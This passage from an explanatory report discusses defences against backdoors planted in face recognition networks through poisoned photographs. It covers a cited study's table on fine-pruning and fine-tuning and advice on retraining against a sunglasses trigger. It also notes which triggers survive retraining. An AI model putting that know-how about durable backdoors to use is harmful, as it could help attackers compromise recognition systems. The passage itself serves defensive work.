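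Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, tested both defences on a face recognition network covering 500 people. They used a simple *BadNets* backdoor, with a trigger added to the images digitally. A stronger attack held up better against both defences but required the attacker to control the training.

| Measure | Before | After fine-pruning | After fine-tuning |
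|---|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor, attack success | 83% | 11% | 3% |
| Simple backdoor, accuracy on clean images | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| Stronger attack, attack success | 88% | 76% | 41% |
| Stronger attack, accuracy on clean images | 92% | 89% | 93% |

The first two rows are the relevant ones for an attacker who can only add photographs to the training data. Their results are encouraging but preliminary, with one figure per setting. An unpoisoned network reached 100% accuracy on this collection, so the backdoor had already lowered accuracy by eight percentage points, which a careful developer would have noticed.

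Retraining on clean photographs can change the network's features so that it detects the trigger less well, even though such photographs may fail to dilute a backdoor during the original training. Zhao and colleagues think retraining worked so well here because the collection had only 14 photographs of each person, which makes a network more likely to forget what it learned earlier. A backdoor in a network trained on hundreds of photographs per person could be harder to remove.

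Some triggers survive retraining much better. The same study also tested a pattern blended into the whole image, the technique that Chen and colleagues introduced. On pictures of everyday objects and traffic signs, this trigger still worked at least 86% of the time after fine-tuning. Neither result shows how well a real sunglasses trigger would survive, because sunglasses are neither a small stamp nor a pattern across the whole picture. Pruning may also be less effective against real sunglasses. If worn sunglasses activate many of the same neurons as clean faces, as the Chicago correlations suggest, few neurons will be both inactive on clean photographs and important to the backdoor.

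Retraining the network on correctly labeled photographs of people in many kinds of glasses should help more than retraining it on photographs of bare faces. If the firm knows what the trigger looks like, it can photograph its own staff in similar glasses and retrain on those images. The network may still react to other triggers afterwards.

A firm with enough trusted photographs could also delete the suspect ones and train a new network. Retraining the old network makes more sense when the trusted set is small, for example ten new pictures of each of the 200 employees where the original set had 90 of each. Someone other than the person who collected the original set should take the new pictures.
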